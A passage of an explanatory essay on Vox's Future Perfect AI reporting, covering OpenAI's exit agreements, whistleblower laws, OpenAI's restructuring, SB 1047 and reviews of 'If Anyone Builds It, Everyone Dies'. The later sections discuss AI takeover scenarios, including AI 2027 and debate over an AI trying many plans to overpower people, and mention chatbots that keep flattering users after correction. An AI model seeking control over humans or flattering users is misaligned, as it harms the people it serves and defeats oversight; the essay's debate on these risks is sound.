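OpenAI's claim that it had never cancelled anyone's equity may well have been true, but it was weak evidence of how the company would treat someone who refused to sign. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused. Kokotajlo had left in April, so his 60 days had not run out when the company made the claim.

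The article's most striking evidence is the signature page, which Piper wrote had three signatures, all of them Altman's. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he had known about the clauses after all. They prove that Altman, as chief executive, approved papers giving OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity and to choose who could sell, so junior staff could not have invented that power when they wrote the exit forms.

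Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers prepare. It also doesn't prove that he knew his staff were using them to threaten people. His phrase "this was happening" could refer to the clauses or to the threats. OpenAI did not respond when Piper asked whether the documents contradicted him.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to change its corporate form. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about the exit agreements. Markov was then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration is better evidence of how far trust in Altman had fallen than of what Altman had read in 2023.

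### What OpenAI changed

Altman's first offer, on 18 May, was to let any worried former employee contact him. Former staff wanted something more definite, and a private conversation with Altman was unlikely to reassure them, since some told Piper they were afraid of him.

OpenAI went much further on 22 and 23 May, when it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also removed nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ones they had already signed, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this freed most former employees.

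Piper called it "a huge step forward" but pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to let its critics sell their equity. The holding company's documents still gave it complete discretion over who could join a tender offer, so OpenAI could still carry out the second threat even though it had apologized for the first. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would apply the same sales limits to current and former employees.

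There is a strong case that Piper's articles caused these changes. Bloomberg traced the employees' complaints to Vox's report, and OpenAI conceded more over the following six days as more details came out. Altman and Kwon both said the company had begun fixing the forms about a month earlier. If so, the review began around the time Kokotajlo left without signing, and his refusal may have prompted it. But there is no sign that OpenAI had told former employees they were free before Piper's first article. She can reasonably take credit for speeding up the change and extending it to people who had already left.

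### The right to warn and the laws that followed

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Kokotajlo was one of seven who gave their names. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments had so little oversight. Existing whistleblower laws helped little because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet illegal.

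They asked companies to accept four principles. Companies would not forbid criticism about risk or punish it by interfering with vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. They would allow open criticism that protected trade secrets, and they would not retaliate against people who made confidential information public after other routes had failed. The last principle asked the most of companies, because it would let an employee decide that the proper channels had failed. The letter described no particular dangerous incident, and a sceptical article in the newsletter Platformer had the headline *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

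The first principle nearly describes the exit agreements. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, had said in May that he signed OpenAI's agreement only to keep his vested equity, so OpenAI's concessions probably made it easier for people like him to speak. Still, Kokotajlo was willing to speak before Piper published anything, and the signatories' complaints were broader than hers.

The link between Piper's reporting and the regulators is weaker. In July, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but their legal argument differed from Piper's. They objected that OpenAI's nondisparagement terms made no exception for reports to the commission, according to Whistleblower Network News. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking for the revised agreements and the number of employees who had requested permission to give information to federal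 authorities. He cited the complaint, the open letter and two Washington Post articles, but not Vox.

In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for it. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues argued for a stronger version, opening with Kokotajlo's choice between his equity and his right to speak. California passed an AI safety law with whistleblower protections in 2025, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who it protects. Piper's reporting gave supporters of these laws their clearest example, though whistleblower advocates had objected to gag clauses for years.

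Piper had also said that the other leading AI companies had no similar policies, which turned out to be only partly right. In the summer of 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that his company had routinely put nondisparagement terms into severance agreements, and that some agreements had not made clear whether people could disclose that they had signed such terms. He said Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. The difference matters because people can turn down a severance payment, which is extra money, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take away pay they had already earned.

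How freely people still at OpenAI could speak remained unsettled. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers. They said it was punishing them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers.

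The three researchers could argue their case in public, which few former employees had dared to do before May 2024. But the 2024 changes covered only what people could say after they left. OpenAI could still enforce confidentiality rules against its current staff, and outsiders have little way of telling whether a company is protecting real secrets or getting rid of critics.

### Vox Media's deal with OpenAI

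On 29 May 2024, a week after Piper published the contracts, Vox's parent company, Vox Media, announced a partnership with OpenAI. The deal let OpenAI use Vox Media's current and archived articles to train its models and to answer questions in ChatGPT, with credit and links. In return, Vox Media could use OpenAI's technology in its products, including a gift-finding tool, and in its advertising business. The companies did not disclose the price, so readers could not judge how much Vox Media stood to lose if the relationship went bad.

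Its journalists had no warning of the deal. Their union said it had "serious concerns" about the effect on its members and about the ethics and environmental costs of generative AI, and demanded that management answer its questions. Piper wrote publicly that she was frustrated that the company had not consulted its writers. She said Vox's editor-in-chief had assured her in writing that Vox wanted more coverage like that of the previous two weeks and would never interfere with it. She said she would quit if that assurance was false.

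There is no evidence that the deal affected the May articles, although it must have been close to completion when they came out. The risk was that editors might later become more cautious without being told to, and a disclosure line under an article cannot rule that out. Piper's threat to resign gave readers a little more protection, since her resignation would have been a visible warning, but only against interference she knew about.

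Walsh criticised the deal in Vox itself that same week, in an essay headlined *This article is OpenAI training data*. He borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the whole world to make them. Walsh thought AI companies were pursuing data and market share in much the same way, and might ruin the publishers they depended on. If a chatbot answers a question using a news article, the reader has less reason to visit the site that paid for the reporting. The site then earns less and publishes less, and eventually there is less good writing to train the next model. Licensing fees can slow this for a publisher as large as Vox Media, but most small websites have no such deal and could lose their readers to chatbots.

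## OpenAI's restructuring, disputes over AI doom and the staff departures

In autumn 2024 OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a charity, was negotiating to become a more ordinary company. Piper explained in *Inside OpenAI's multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company* (October 2024) that it could not legally just declare itself a business, as many people assumed, and that the charity was really preparing to sell nearly everything it owned. She wanted to know what it would get in return. A disclosure that Vox Media had a partnership with OpenAI appeared below the article's second paragraph.

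### What the charity had to sell

A charity may sell any of its property, but it has to get a fair market price and keep spending the money on its mission. Piper gave the example of a charity that owns a plot of land. It can sell the land to pay for more of its work, but selling it cheaply to a director's nephew is a crime, which the tax authorities or the state's attorney general may investigate. The best-known precedent is Mastercard, which banks founded as a nonprofit. When it became a public company, it set up a separate foundation, which had $47 billion by 2024.

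OpenAI's case was harder because its property was difficult to price. Since 2019 the nonprofit had controlled a for-profit company that capped investors' returns, for most of them at 100 times what they had put in. The nonprofit had a great deal of intellectual property, control of the company, and a claim on all profits above those caps.

The Information had reported that the nonprofit would receive at least a quarter of the new company, worth at least $37 billion on paper. Some of Piper's experts suspected that this figure covered only what was easy to measure, such as the intellectual property and business agreements. Buyers often pay about 40 percent more for shares that bring control of a company, which would raise the value of a $37 billion stake to about $52 billion.

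The claim on profits above the cap could be worth even more. If, to use invented numbers, investors have put in $10 billion, they can take out up to $1 trillion. A 1 percent chance that OpenAI makes $5 trillion in profit would then give the nonprofit a 1 percent chance of receiving the other $4 trillion. That chance is worth $40 billion before any discount for the wait, more than the whole stake under discussion. Mowshowitz, whose analysis Piper quoted, thought a fair price would leave the nonprofit with a majority of the shares, or at least $80 billion.

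Hardly anyone in the negotiations had a reason to hold out for a large share for the nonprofit, since a smaller one meant more for everybody else. OpenAI and Microsoft had each hired an investment bank to negotiate ownership of the new company. The newest investors could reportedly ask for their money back, more than $6 billion, if the conversion took longer than two years. Piper described the nonprofit's directors as capable people whom Altman had picked because they would not get in his way. Regulators could still object, but Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, warned that "the law has a way of getting weak" when sums like $150 billion are involved.

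Piper nevertheless rejected Elon Musk's accusation that OpenAI's leaders had drained a charity to enrich themselves. She had interviewed them over six years and believed they had sincerely wanted to build a lab that served the public, then discovered how much money it would need. She also doubted that the nonprofit's control was worth keeping, since the board had tried to use it in November 2023 and failed, and she thought a rich foundation might do more good. But if the nonprofit received only a quarter of the company when careful estimates put its share at more than half, she wrote, people could fairly call it a bait and switch.

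The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI's restructuring to go ahead on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, a stake OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft got about 27 percent. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, but the foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, which Piper had expected it to give up.

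The nonprofit's stake is almost exactly the quarter of the company that Piper had warned about. It is worth far more than the $80 billion estimate, but mainly because investors' valuation of OpenAI had more than tripled in a year. The nonprofit lost most in the extreme case the cap was designed for. In the example above, the old rules would have given it $4 trillion of the $5 trillion, whereas 26 percent is $1.3 trillion, plus whatever the extra shares bring. In exchange, it kept control. That is a real improvement on the deal Piper described, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed, so her doubt about whether the nonprofit would ever use that control still applies.

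### Samuel on Anthropic and California's safety bill

Samuel (2024), in *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*, disagreed with OpenAI's critics, who often cited Anthropic as proof that a company could do better. By August 2024, Anthropic was resisting parts of a California safety bill, website owners were accusing it of copying their pages without permission, and regulators were examining its investments from Google and Amazon. Samuel blamed the market more than the people. She cited a 2022 paper in which Anthropic staff had warned that profit and prestige would push companies to release models they did not fully understand. If the staff were right, even conscientious founders would act like their rivals until governments changed the incentives.

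The California bill, SB 1047, was an attempt to do that. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, and could have been liable if a model caused a catastrophe. Piper had framed the central question in June 2024 as whether an AI model is more like a car or a search engine. A manufacturer that skips safety tests and sells a deadly car has to pay damages, but a search engine company usually doesn't have to if its results lead a murderer to instructions.

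Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, changed it after hearing from Anthropic and others. According to KQED, he removed a planned state oversight office and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September. Fortune (2024) reported that he objected to its strict standards for "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted a law about risky uses of AI, such as those involving critical decisions or sensitive data. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the final version had been imperfect but "a promising first step".

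The strength of Newsom's objection depends on which danger the law is meant to prevent. A small model that screens loan applicants can do more damage than a large one that writes poems, so a law against biased or careless decisions should regulate models by how they are used. But if the danger is that a very capable system might escape its developers' control, as Piper and Samuel feared, the law has to cover the largest models regardless of use. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener that still singled out the largest developers, but mainly required them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

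The fight over SB 1047 partly supports Samuel's argument. After companies lobbied him, Wiener dropped the bill's provision for suing before a disaster occurred, which was the part most likely to prevent one. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed even the weaker bill, while Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Companies facing much the same market behaved differently, so the character of their leaders still mattered.

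### Measuring progress and imagining 2027

The urgency of all this depended on how fast AI was improving, and in January 2025 Piper wrote that the pace was becoming hard to measure. Models were getting top marks on tests almost as quickly as researchers could write them. When two models both score close to 100 percent, the test cannot show how much better the newer one is.

That spring Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors. It is a forecast written as a story with dated events. AI systems take over more and more AI research, each generation speeds up the next, and by the end of 2027 they far surpass people. In one ending, competition with China keeps the developers going and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down long enough to regain control, though a small committee then holds enormous power. In Vox,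 Piper examined how realistic the scenario was. She had explained the same feedback loop in 2018, but Kokotajlo's group added dates, so readers could check the forecast as the months passed.

Vox also returned to the dispute between researchers who fear future AI systems and those who study present harms. In March 2025 its science podcast, *Unexplainable*, released *Good Robot*, a four-part series hosted by Julia Longoria and made with Future Perfect. Longoria interviewed people from both groups and let each side explain its fears. Piper had claimed in 2022 that the two groups were working on one problem. The series was a fairer test of that claim than an article by Piper could be, because she had taken a side long before.

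### Two reviews of one book

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow modern AI from huge amounts of text rather than designing it piece by piece, and that a superintelligent system made this way would kill everyone. They therefore want a worldwide ban, enforced by bombing data centres if necessary. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

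Samuel reviewed the book for Future Perfect in an essay that also ran under the headline *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She compared reading it to looking at the drawing that can be either a rabbit or a duck. The danger seemed obvious while she was reading, but when she turned to the people she called normalists, who expect AI to be a big but manageable change, like electricity, they seemed right instead. Samuel trained in philosophy and was used to weighing arguments against each other, so she took her difficulty as a clue that these were whole worldviews. A worldview combines basic assumptions, ways of reading evidence and making predictions, and values. When these are presented as one smooth story, a reader can easily miss a faulty assumption.

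Samuel was struck by the certainty of Yudkowsky, who had put the chance of catastrophe at 99.5 percent, and Soares, who told her it was "above 95 percent". Soares disliked even the word "risk", arguing that nobody in a car speeding towards a cliff talks about gravity risk. Samuel did not side with the normalists either. When Vox recommended her essay to newsletter subscribers, it said she thought the best way to see AI's future might be "something else entirely".

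Piper had left Vox by then, and reviewed the book for a new magazine, The Argument, in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* She thought the only question that mattered was whether its central claim was true, so she took the argument apart. She found three premises that the authors defend at length:

- A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
- It would almost certainly want something that destroys people as a side effect.
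- Every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

She also found two claims that they mostly assume. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that there is no point in waiting for clearer warnings.

Piper accepted the first premise without hesitation, for reasons drawn from being a parent. A 5-year-old covered in superglue cannot understand how his mother knows who took it from the garage. Any plan he makes to lock her in a room so he can eat ice cream will fail, because he doesn't know enough to see what would trap her. People trying to contain a superintelligence would be in the child's position.

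Piper was much less sure of the rest. Companies cannot reliably stop chatbots from flattering users or failing suicidal teenagers, but training does make some behaviour dependable, since a chatbot will correctly answer 2 + 2 every time. Piper said the book left her as uncertain as before about whether developers could shape what an AI wants. That is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in which she accepts the claim in the book's title and bets only that nobody will manage to build such a system.

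Her list of hidden premises makes Samuel's complaint more precise, but it also shows that Samuel's headline goes too far, because the book does contain an argument. That argument depends heavily on two steps that the book does little to defend, which is the sort of weakness Samuel told readers to look for. Both writers also described chatbots that persuade users they are geniuses and keep flattering them after the companies have tried to correct it, and both took this as a sign that developers do not control what they have made.

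Both had doubts, but Samuel used hers to look for a better account of AI than either camp offered, while Piper thought the existing uncertainty was already enough reason to act. Piper wanted the government to forbid companies from building superintelligence, and argued that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, nobody would spend much time wondering whether it was exaggerating. In 2018 she had called only for more research.

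Defenders of the book thought its critics focused too much on Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which does not discuss Samuel's essay, Mowshowitz agreed that the two were overconfident but said their argument didn't depend on it. The book's title makes a conditional claim. A person can think that superintelligence is decades away, or that the chance of disaster is 20 percent rather than 99, and still conclude that nobody should build it. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the book because of its tone, but a weaker one to Samuel, who asked which assumptions produced such high odds.

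The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the book's story of an AI takeover needs many unlikely things to happen in a row, and their probabilities multiply. A plan with five steps, each with an even chance of success, works about 3 percent of the time. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story tries many plans at once and expects most of them to fail. At those odds, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 47 percent of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, because an early failure might alert people to the others, but Mowshowitz doubted that anyone would shut down the data centres at the first sign of trouble.

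The disagreement that matters most for policy is over how much warning people will get. Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk argued that if AI improves gradually, people will get several chances to notice a problem and fix it. Piper similarly thought the weakest part of the book was the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Mowshowitz denied that the book's argument depends on a sudden jump, but he called the years in which AI is useful without being overwhelmingly clever "a major source of hope". If those years last long enough, researchers can study dangerous behaviour in systems too weak to overpower people. Even then, developers would have to stop when the warnings came, and Samuel and Piper had both spent years describing why companies might not.

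Collier also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had reached the same conclusions about language models as they had about earlier, different kinds of AI. Their pessimism is not new. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with a 2022 April Fool's post, not entirely a joke, in which one of the institute's founders announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". Mowshowitz answered that language models are different, but not in ways that change the conclusion. He may be right. Still, reaching the same conclusion after so large a change in the technology is at least some evidence for Samuel's view that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends largely on their basic assumptions.

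### Where the writers went

By the time of the book dispute, the group that had produced Future Perfect's best-known AI reporting was breaking up. In August 2025, *The left gets a new publication* (Tani, 2025) reported that The Argument had hired Piper, then a contributing editor at Future Perfect, as a staff writer. Matthews left in October after 12 years at Vox to join Open Philanthropy, according to *Vox senior correspondent Matthews is departing* (Roush, 2025). Open Philanthropy soon renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Walsh also joined it in August 2026 as a senior editor and writer, Roush reported.

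The Argument, Piper's new employer, had raised about $4 million from investors including Open Philanthropy, Arnold Ventures and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Within about a year, two of Future Perfect's leading figures had gone to work for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and a third had joined a magazine it partly owned. Piper had said in 2019 that Future Perfect would probably refuse Open Philanthropy's money.

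Silverman (2025), in *A Losing “Argument”* for The Nation, dismissed The Argument as a project of "billionaires and the rationalist thinkers who love them", and suggested that its writers would find left-wing demands illiberal if their pay depended on very rich people. He also called Piper's work at Vox "tech-boosting", a poor description of a reporter who published OpenAI's exit agreements and a few weeks later called for a ban on what the largest AI companies said they were trying to build.

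His point about the donors is stronger. One of the backers he named was Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a rule that slowed Anthropic's competitors could help both his cause and his investment.

Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, told Tani that the publication would have no "formal relationship" with the abundance movement, which campaigns for faster growth and building and which several of its contributors support. Her answer doesn't address the question about donors. A better reply is that Piper had taken AI risk seriously in print since 2018, long before she worked for anyone Open Philanthropy funded, and that Silverman gave no example of an article that a donor had changed. Matthews and Walsh also stopped covering the grant-maker for Vox when they joined it.

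Donors can influence coverage without changing any article, though, by hiring and funding people who already agree with them. Writers who share a rich foundation's priorities then have more places to work than those who don't. Reporters also face a conflict of interest when they cover organisations that may later employ them, as officials do when they regulate an industry they hope to join. Vox's rules on disclosing grants could not help with this, because reporters cannot disclose a job that nobody has offered them yet.

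By autumn 2025, Walsh and Samuel were writing most of Future Perfect's AI coverage. Walsh called Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, an "unholy abomination", and Samuel wrote advice for people who believed their chatbot had become conscious. When Walsh left the next summer, Samuel was the only one remaining of the four writers who had shaped the section's AI coverage since 2022. She had also written more critically about effective altruism than the other three.
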